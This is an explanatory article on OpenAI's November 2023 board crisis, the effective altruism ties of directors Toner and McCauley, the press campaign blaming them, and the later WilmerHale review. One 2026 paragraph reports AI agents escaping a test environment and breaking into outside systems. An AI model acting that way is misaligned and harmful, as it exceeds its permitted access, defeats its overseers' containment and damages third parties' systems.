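# OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis and the renewed scrutiny of the safety community's bet on OpenAI

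## The 2017 grant, the board seat and the five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. By 22 November Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a movement some of whose members had worried about advanced AI for years before ChatGPT existed. Much of the coverage treated the episode as harm that effective altruists had done to a thriving company. The episode also revived an older argument about whether people who fear AI should work with the companies that build it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and gained a seat on its board,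 and critics now asked whether that had been wise.

### OpenAI and the board that controlled it

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and a group of researchers and engineers started OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated goal in the founding announcement was to advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever directed the research, and Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Backers pledged $1 billion, but it is unclear whether the founders ever raised that much, according to *OpenAI's alignment problem* in the technology newsletter Platformer. Musk left the board in February 2018.

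Research of this kind turned out to need far more money than donors were likely to give. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it had set up a company under the nonprofit, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. Under this "capped-profit" arrangement, as OpenAI called it, investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a backer who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

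The nonprofit's board controlled the company, OpenAI LP, which owed its first duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

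In practice this meant that the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone who had put money in. The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, with no warning and no formal meeting. Microsoft, by far the largest backer, had no seat and no vote. (The structure has changed since. As OpenAI now describes it, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.)

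### Effective altruism, the safety community and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Much of its work is unrelated to AI. GiveWell, for example, compares charities by how much good they do with a donation. But some effective altruists concluded early on that advanced AI could be very dangerous and that hardly anyone was funding work on the problem. As Platformer explains, EA groups often support work that other funders do not, and they were early funders of research into AI's long-term consequences. They feared that AI progress would compound until it produced a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, before anyone had prepared for it.

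By November 2023 the movement already had a poor reputation. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most famous adherents, had set out to get rich quickly so he could give the money away, and had defrauded customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX of billions of dollars. FTX had collapsed a year earlier.

The safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, because EA donors paid for much of the early work, but some people belong to only one of the two. An effective altruist may give a tenth of their income to malaria charities and have no interest in AI. Conversely, Sutskever spent part of 2023 leading work on a central safety question, how to keep superintelligent systems from harming people, yet Platformer names only Toner and McCauley as directors who had worked in the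 EA movement.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier co-founded GiveWell, was its executive director in 2017. Risks from advanced AI were one of its focus areas, within a larger programme on global catastrophic risks.

### The terms of the grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and the foundation responded with its own proposal. The published terms were $30 million in general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). General support meant that OpenAI could decide how to spend the money, so nothing in the grant tied it to safety work. It was the largest grant the foundation had recommended in this area.

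Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Karnofsky and one other board member, whom the foundation did not name, were to jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky was to visit the office about once a week for all-hands and other meetings, and to argue there for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), close analysis of the policy problems that AI might raise, and good basic research. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years, before deciding on any renewal.

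The announcement ended with a short section disclosing personal relationships. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister, Daniela. Someone other than the official who investigated the grant had written the text, and OpenAI's staff had reviewed it before publication.

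The Amodeis went on to start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up the board seat in the autumn of 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. John Loeber compiled the timeline from tax filings and archived web pages the day after Altman's dismissal. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research centre that studies whether AI models might threaten the people who make them. He returned in September 2026 as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

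### The six directors

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive and had been on the board since the founding. Brockman was the company's president and the board's chairman. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been a research scientist at Google before helping to found OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*, Sutskever had announced earlier in 2023 that he was co-leading "Superalignment", a project to keep future superintelligent systems from harming humanity, with a fifth of the company's computing power allocated to it.

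The other three were independent directors and held no equity in OpenAI:

- Adam D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, ran the question-and-answer website Quora and had joined the board in April 2018. Quora had also built Poe, a chat service that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in November 2018. In testimony that The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, McCauley recalled having been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure at the time.
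- Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre on technology and national security. OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment in September of that year and mentioned that Toner had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy while at Open Philanthropy. Toner had also studied China's AI industry. Karnofsky had invited Toner to take over the seat.

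McCauley and Toner also both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British-founded research organisation that, according to Loeber, got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also paid for the creation of CSET, Toner's employer, with a grant of $55 million over five years.

The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023 because three directors left and nobody replaced them. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped down to avoid conflicts with other investments. Loeber dates his departure to January, based on Hoffman's own LinkedIn profile, although the press reported it only in March. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, resigned on 23 March, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left on 13 July to run for president. These departures reduced the number of votes needed to remove a director or a chief executive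 from five to four, so the votes of Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were enough.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman of the decision on a video call at about noon, California time, minutes before it took effect. Brockman learned of it on a separate call soon afterwards. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example then or in the following days. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman. He was to keep his job but quit within hours. The director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned too.

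Microsoft had little notice of this. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella (2023), wrote the same day in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that the company had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed to the partnership, "and to Mira and the team".

On Saturday 18 November, investors including Microsoft began pressing for Altman's return. Journalists reported that evening that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, but the deadline for a deal passed without one. Altman wanted changes to the company before returning, including a different board.

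On **Sunday 19 November**, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), citing a later Bloomberg report, recounts that Murati was working to bring Altman back and that the board responded by replacing her. Her successor was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch and the second interim chief executive in three days. The board also considered other outsiders. Two technology executives reportedly turned the job down, and Dario Amodei, then running Anthropic, reportedly refused to discuss a deal that might have merged the two companies.

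That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft would also hire any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

On **Monday 20 November**, employees began signing a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted by Black Enterprise. The usual count is 745 of 770 employees. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report, puts it at 747 by the end of the day. Either figure is about 97 per cent of the company.

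Sutskever was among the signatories. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he had written that morning in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced, adding that he would do everything he could to reunite the company. Colleagues had been pressing him all weekend to change sides, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. His reversal left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the holdouts, but they were still a majority of the four-person board and for the moment kept their seats. Meanwhile, venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI were looking into legal action against them, and rival AI companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

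**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** Late on Tuesday evening OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive with a new initial board. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, so many accounts date his return to 22 November. PBS reported that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and former chair of Twitter's board, would lead the new board. Its other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman accepted that they would not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events. Nadella welcomed the new board as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

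Altman and Taylor announced the formal handover in messages to the staff on 29 November. Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were no longer directors, and Sutskever's future at the company was still under discussion. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for "investing a huge amount of effort" in reaching the settlement. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley resigned, while the Associated Press report in Newsday described both women as "ousted". The two descriptions are compatible, since the staff had demanded the resignations and the settlement gave the seats to other people.

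Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo remained. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review, and OpenAI announced three more directors the same day.

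## The charge that safety advocates caused the crisis

By the time Altman had his job back, many investors, executives and columnists blamed effective altruists for the crisis. They argued, roughly, that effective altruists had come to believe AI might wipe out humanity, and that a few of them had obtained seats on the board of the world's leading AI company, which they could control without owning any of it. When the company succeeded, by this account, these directors became frightened and fired the person most responsible, without an explanation or a plan for what would follow. The critics said this nearly destroyed a company worth more than $80 billion and put at risk a technology that could benefit everyone.

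The accusation contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Fear of extinction motivated the dismissal.
- The insularity of effective altruism explains why the directors handled it so badly.
- People with such beliefs should not have power over a company.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, directors can have ordinary reasons for dismissing a chief executive and still handle the dismissal badly. But most articles from November 2023 treated the claims as one.

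Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote an opinion article for The Information, a technology news site, after the first weekend of the crisis. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" for endangering the benefits of AI. Without naming Toner, he cited her job title at Georgetown as the sort of fancy credential that can lead to "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate. He argued that the best companies are led by their founders, and that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones.

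Khosla also made a moral argument, though his insults make it easy to miss. He asked readers to imagine free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. If AI can deliver those things, slowing it down deprives people of lifesaving care and children of schooling, and a director who thinks only about extinction is ignoring much of what is at stake.

### Fear of extinction as the motive

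The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* made the fullest argument about motive. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, which sounded like misconduct, but an OpenAI executive then told staff that the decision was "not made in response to malfeasance". The article argued that the accusation therefore looked like a pretext for some other motive. It said the four directors shared the belief that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and concluded that the affair was about ideology and "the exiling of perceived heretics" who had developed AI too fast.

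The directors turned to Emmett Shear as interim chief executive only after Murati, and reportedly after at least two outsiders had declined. Shear had said in September 2023 that he would cut the pace of AI development from a "10 to a two", and had described the risk of extinction in very strong terms. A board that wanted to slow OpenAI down might well pick someone with those views, but his appointment is weaker evidence of that motive because he was not the board's first choice.

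The elimination argument has its own weakness, because the message used to rule out misconduct also rules out safety. Mike Solana's *OpenAI, the Complete Story* quotes more of the message, which came from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Lightcap ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and called the dismissal a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. He was also speaking for the management, which had not taken part in the decision, so the message is weak evidence either way.

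A remark about the company's survival did more damage. The employees complained in their letter that the directors had suggested that destroying OpenAI would be "consistent with its mission". Solana, citing the New York Times, attributed the remark to Toner and treated it as proof of fanaticism. The remark was alarming to hear from a director for people with money in OpenAI or a job there, but it was also close to the terms they had all signed, which put the mission before their own interests.

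Other writers made the same connection with more caution. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, the opening of a Forbes article from a free-market think tank in Washington, held that the real story "may be" the board's concerns about AI safety, which it traced to the movement's influence in Silicon Valley. The Wall Street Journal gave an account by Robert McMillan and Deepa Seetharaman the headline *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*. On the social network X, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that the board had "just torched $80B of value", but only on the condition that this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

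Some reporting supported these suspicions. *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, a post circulated under the Lifeboat Foundation's name, cited reports that McCauley and Toner thought Altman was pushing too fast towards dangerous forms of AI, and that the fight was over how quickly to commercialise it. But none of this came from the directors themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and worries about its risks, concluded in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's conduct towards the board was the real cause.

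### Insularity and the way the directors acted

Critics who blamed the movement's insularity had more evidence, because the events were public. Even without knowing why the directors had acted, anyone could see that they had misjudged how Microsoft and the staff would react.

In the Semafor article *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy*, Matsakis and Albergotti (2023) traced the directors' mistakes to the culture of effective altruism. They wrote of the movement's "strange detachment from practical expertise", and of followers who seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", in a passage that Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quoted the next day. On this view, effective altruists mostly talk to each other, so they are used to winning arguments among people who share their assumptions and have little practice persuading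 employees, investors or the press.

Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, blamed the directors' incentives. Most boards have a financial reason to want the company to do well, but OpenAI's independent directors had none. Solana argued that when money isn't at stake, people act for status, and that these directors wanted status only from other effective altruists, a group he called a "decel cult". In his account, the group most admired Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for many years that AI will probably kill everyone. On his theory, the directors acted to please a small circle of believers and failed to notice how the decision looked to everyone else.

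This theory could explain how intelligent people blundered so badly, but Solana had little evidence for it. He cited Yudkowsky's posts about the dismissal and Yudkowsky's unprompted denial that he had influence over the board. He did not identify any decision that a director made to impress other effective altruists.

The theory also has to account for D'Angelo and Sutskever. As Obsolete objected, both were senior executives at companies they had co-founded, yet they voted for the same dismissal, carried out in the same way. Inexperience may explain part of what Toner and McCauley got wrong, but it explains much less about a decision that needed all four votes.

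### Who should control an AI company

On Wednesday 22 November Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, wrote to his staff about the crisis. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere's CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) reported that the letter criticised the effective altruism movement's "self righteousness". Gomez wrote that when people believe they are uniquely qualified to save humanity, "they tend to be willing to take extreme actions towards that end".

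This is probably the best version of the argument against giving such people power, because it depends on how people behave when they think everything is at stake, not on what happened between Altman and the board. If a director puts even a small probability on human extinction, almost any loss to the company will look acceptable by comparison, including the loss of the company itself. Staff, customers and investors then cannot bargain with that director, because nothing they can offer matters as much as preventing extinction.

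Gomez also had a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with OpenAI. In the same letter, he told employees that their company was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators". He boasted that Cohere had turned down large investments from cloud providers because they came with conditions, a dig at arrangements like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft.

Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, collected posts from the first weekend, some of which called for practical changes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, wanted Altman to return, the board to consist of "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and the nonprofit to become an ordinary corporation. An anonymous account called Beff Jezos accused effective altruists of planning to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt", and advised founders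 to keep them off their boards. Matt Parlmer, who runs a manufacturing company in Michigan, told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance and that nobody sensible would want them around for some time.

Much of this was a complaint about how OpenAI was set up, with most directors holding no stake in the company. A retired judge or a public health official on the board would have had no more of a stake than Toner. Solana was abusive about the board, but he also asked who had designed such a structure, and why so many people who love start-ups were now cheering for Microsoft. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote of the technology industry's unanimity. He still thought a powerful AI would probably be better off in Microsoft's hands than in the old board's.

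### How the articles tied the directors to the movement

Most of the articles relied on lists of affiliations. Some of these lists existed before the dismissal. Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'*, which appeared while Altman was still chief executive, told readers that most of the six directors had ties to effective altruism. The articles between them reported the following:

| Director | Ties to effective altruism, as reported | Who reported them |
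|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Former job at Open Philanthropy; talks at EA conferences; a 2020 post on an EA website about staying motivated; a role at the Centre for the Governance of AI | The Daily Beast, Gizmodo, Solana |
| Tasha McCauley | Seat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism; a role at the Centre for the Governance of AI | The Daily Beast, Gizmodo, Solana |
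| Adam D'Angelo | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook; sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana; voiced similar concerns about AI | Matsakis and Albergotti |
| Ilya Sutskever | Long-held belief that AI could threaten humanity's existence | The Daily Beast, Matsakis and Albergotti |

The ties to the movement get much weaker further down the table. Toner and McCauley had worked for its organisations or helped to govern them, while D'Angelo knew the man who funds many of those organisations. Obsolete found 87 mentions of Toner on the movement's main online forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo, and the long-standing effective altruists it asked did not consider D'Angelo one of them. The evidence for Sutskever's tie is an opinion about AI that many people outside the movement share.

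Altman also believed that AI might be catastrophic. The Daily Beast acknowledged that he "also harbors concerns about AI risk", and in May 2023 he had signed a public statement on the danger with hundreds of researchers. Gizmodo joked that readers should ignore any search results from before 2022 linking him to effective altruism. The belief alone therefore could not distinguish the directors who dismissed Altman from Altman himself. The articles also needed to show that the directors would act on it and Altman would not, and a list of past jobs is little evidence of that.

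Some of the lists included material that had little to do with the board. The Daily Beast moved from Toner's job at Georgetown to the university's links with China, and then to the persecution of the Uyghurs, about which it said effective altruists were "strangely quiet". It also claimed that Open Philanthropy had founded Toner's research centre with nearly $100 million, although the founding grant was $55 million. By December the whole charge could be directed at Toner alone. Khosla had written about the religion of "board members", but Fortune presented the line as a reference to Toner's ties.

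**The comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried** was easy to make because a jury had convicted him of fraud only two weeks earlier. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) began by noting that two start-ups, each with a founder named Sam, had imploded in successive Novembers. Roberts called this a funny coincidence and the two men "wildly different", but saw a real overlap in the companies' links to effective altruism. Matsakis and Albergotti took the comparison further, writing that Bankman-Fried had also surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and had repeatedly ignored established norms for judging risky investments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complained more generally that the movement's leaders were prone to "ethical lapses".

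The parallel is weaker than it looks. At FTX the effective altruist was the founder, who had almost no oversight and took customers' money. At OpenAI the effective altruists were overseers who removed a founder, using a power that the bylaws gave them. If there is a common thread, it is that both groups trusted their own judgement over the ordinary rules of business, which is roughly what Matsakis and Albergotti had in mind. That is a reasonable worry about the movement, but it takes more than Bankman-Fried's conviction to show that it applies to Toner and McCauley. In some articles the comparison consisted of little more than placing the names close together. One in the Gulf Times listed Bankman-Fried, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel as believers in effective altruism, mentioned the fraud, and then told readers that OpenAI's directors had ties to the movement. (Semafor had its own link to Bankman-Fried,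 who had put in $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. Obsolete criticised the article for leaving this out.)

The articles also fitted the crisis into an existing story about two opposing camps. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, which Al Majalla republished, described the crisis as the most dramatic sign yet of a divide in Silicon Valley between "doomers", who think that AI could end humanity and want stricter rules, and "boomers", who play down that danger and stress AI's potential for progress. Other articles set the doomers against "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who want technology and capitalism to advance as fast as possible, even if society becomes less stable. Their name parodies effective altruism. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had published a 5,200-word "techno-optimist manifesto" a month earlier,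 responded to Altman's dismissal by posting "E/acc!"

The Free Press wrote that two supporters of effective altruism had launched a "failed coup", and that "the e/accs are in control" now that Altman was back. Its evidence about the staff was one unnamed source, who claimed that almost all of the 770 employees shared the accelerationist outlook. The employees had simpler reasons to want Altman back. One was that his dismissal had thrown into doubt a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at $86 billion.

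Religion was the most common metaphor, and writers on the left used it as freely as investors did. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* discussed the idea of a "quasi-religious schism", although it found an almost religious faith among the technology's boosters too. Roberts and The Daily Beast both repeated The Atlantic's report that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire. According to the same report, he had also led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. The chanting is weak evidence of doomerism, since people who dread a technology do not usually celebrate it.

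### OpenAI's denial and the board's silence

Earlier in the week of the dismissal, the technology publication VentureBeat asked OpenAI about its directors' connections to the movement. A spokesman replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists." Gizmodo quoted the denial with disbelief and set it beside Toner's post and McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures. A few days later the two directors helped dismiss Altman, and the denial began to look like a cover-up. The Daily Beast called it "quickly debunked". Even Obsolete, which rejected most of Semafor's case, thought Semafor was right to challenge the denial.

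The spokesman may have been technically correct, since effective altruism has no membership roll and many people who work for its organisations prefer not to use the label, particularly after FTX. But readers who ask about a director's connections want to know about jobs, boards and funders, and the answer misled them by implying that there were no such ties. When journalists found quite a few within minutes, it looked as if OpenAI had been hiding them, and the theory of an infiltrated board seemed to gain support.

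The infiltration theory does not follow from this, though. The denial came from the company's spokesman, and there is no sign that Toner or McCauley asked for it. The ties had not been secret either. Toner's post was on a public website, and OpenAI's 2021 announcement of her appointment mentioned her earlier work at Open Philanthropy. If anyone wanted to play down the connection in November 2023, it was OpenAI, which had a reputation to protect a year after FTX collapsed.

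Still, the accusers were right about Toner and McCauley's connections to the movement. Both had taken part in its institutions for years, and Toner had inherited a board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant.

They were also right that the board had not explained itself, and this probably did more than anything else to spread their version of events. Four directors had removed the head of one of the world's most closely watched companies and given only one vague phrase as the reason. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI*, a newsletter article on the camps involved, observed that rumours spread when no satisfying answer came, and that one of the most prominent pitted effective altruists against accelerationists. The University of Edinburgh made the same observation in an article about the two camps. Several of the accusers admitted they were guessing. Roberts wrote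 that it was "hard to know for sure" how much effective altruism had contributed, and Lichtenberg that the exact reasons were still not public. Without a specific account from the directors in the first days, the most newsworthy thing reporters had to examine was the directors' known beliefs.

The damage spread well beyond the two women. Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle*, which was more sympathetic than Matsakis and Albergotti's article, noted that the board was "stacked with serious believers in AI risk" and that the affair had made it easy to mock anyone with such worries. It quoted Mowshowitz, who was used to hearing that some event would discredit concern about AI for good. He wrote that this time the claim was "several orders of magnitude louder and more credible".

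### The accusation in 2026

In 2026 critics revived the accusation against new targets. In July, OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside computer systems. A week later, about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the companies were gambling with everyone's lives. To people who already distrusted effective altruists, this looked like the same movement trying again.

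Pirate Wires (2026), where Solana had blamed a "decel cult", was among the first to respond. In August it warned that stock market listings by the big AI companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. It presented this as a windfall for effective altruism, which it described as asking Americans "to care less about America".

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, attacked Coxon's story of a programmer alarmed by his own work. Ben Goertzel is hardly neutral, since he has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence and has little patience with people who want to stop. He described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had taken jobs at AI companies to influence them and had timed his resignation for maximum effect. His evidence was a 2021 fellowship at a London institute that had reportedly received money from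 EA funds, and a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel conceded that the exact sum was "online gossip at this point".

He also cited the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has long encouraged people to work at AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel thought this "isn't a stupid idea", but he objected that Coxon had presented himself as an ordinary engineer. This is a fair point about Coxon's account of himself, but it does not show whether the warning was true, and it has no bearing on OpenAI's old board. Goertzel used Bankman-Fried to remind readers what effective altruism was.

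Wang (2026) made a larger claim in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" to turn the agents' escape, the open letter and Coxon's resignation into support for a government-mandated slowdown. Like the 2023 articles, it depends heavily on affiliations. Two nonprofits had helped organise the letter, and Wang traced one to effective altruism through its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, and the other through its funders. The ties included Hedley's account on the movement's forum, a talk at one of its conferences in 2016, and a directorship at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

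According to the article, Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the money must have arrived well before Hedley took the post. The other ties show that the letter's organisers moved in EA circles, which is worth knowing about people who lobby the government, but premeditation is a much stronger charge. The campaign followed a security failure at OpenAI that the organisers had not caused, and groups that already wanted a slowdown would have seized on it whether or not they had planned anything together. The article adds no evidence about November 2023, because its case concerns the letter and the politics around it.

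By then the old account no longer described the people involved. In 2023 The Free Press had described almost all of OpenAI's employees as accelerationists, but now employees across the industry were asking the government to slow AI development. Altman was no longer a straightforward boomer either. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported that he and other AI leaders supported pacing the advance of AI's capabilities.

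Christiano was appointed to the OpenAI Foundation's board the day after Coxon resigned. The headline of Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) used "doomer", the label that critics had once applied to Toner and McCauley. Christiano had just written that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

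## The reply that the board acted over Altman's candour

A few writers rejected the critics' account within days of the dismissal. They thought the board had acted for the reason it announced, that it could no longer trust what Altman told it. They had little evidence, because the directors had given no examples. Since then a law firm has reviewed the dismissal, three of the four directors have described it, and lawyers have questioned the main participants under oath. Most of this evidence supports those writers. But several of the falsehoods that colleagues attributed to Altman were about safety procedures, so the candour and safety explanations partly overlap.

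### Rebuttals from November 2023

The day after Semafor's article appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely answered it in his newsletter, Obsolete. He objected to Semafor describing Sutskever's views on AI as sympathetic to effective altruism, and suggested that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking might also count as sympathisers by that standard. Lovely called it a stretch to put most of the blame on the movement, since D'Angelo's ties to it were so thin and two of the four people who voted for the dismissal were company founders.

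He also used the comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried to defend the board. In April 2018 some early employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, tried to force him out because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. These employees were close to effective altruism. They lacked the power to remove him, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Bankman-Fried was a trustee of the US branch. He stayed on its board until 2019. OpenAI's directors did have the power to remove a chief executive they distrusted, and Lovely found it ironic that the movement was being blamed because they had used it.

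Lovely did not defend the way they used it. He called the execution botched and thought effective altruists should have more respect for experience. He also admitted that nobody outside the board knew why it had acted. The best he could offer was a precedent: Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had removed Altman from its leadership in 2019 over similar concerns that he put his own interests first. (Graham has disputed later accounts of that departure.)

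Zvi Mowshowitz also blamed Altman's conduct towards the board. Emmett Shear was better placed to know, because the directors had just hired him as interim chief executive. He said publicly that they had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Shear was very worried about AI and would probably have sympathised with a safety motive. But he had taken over a company in revolt and had good reason to calm its staff.

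### The dispute over Toner's paper

The first specific quarrel to become public was about a research paper Toner published in October 2023. It included some criticism of OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Altman then tried to remove her from the board.

Sutskever, who later voted with Toner to dismiss Altman, at first took Altman's side in this quarrel. In a deposition two years later, he said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and at one point supported the idea. He also said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023. This makes it harder to see the four directors as a group united by fear of AI, since one of them had wanted another gone only weeks before the vote.

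The other directors seem to have cared most about how Altman went about it. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on the 2026 trial. The board could detect this kind of falsehood unusually easily, because the directors only had to talk to each other.

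The episode also gave Toner a personal stake, because Altman was trying to remove her from the board when she voted to dismiss him. A sceptic could reasonably discount her account of the reasons. But she cast only one of the four votes, and Sutskever supplied the written case against Altman.

The press reported other possible causes in those weeks. Bloomberg wrote that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October and that Sutskever had then appealed to several directors. In December The Washington Post reported that complaints alleging abusive behaviour by Altman had been a major factor. A rumour also spread that Q*, a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, had alarmed researchers enough that they warned the board. Later evidence supports the reports about management much better than the rumour about Q*.

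### The WilmerHale review

Altman had agreed to an investigation as part of the deal that brought him back. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings:

- The dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. Worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not prompted it, and neither had the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
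- The board's announcement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
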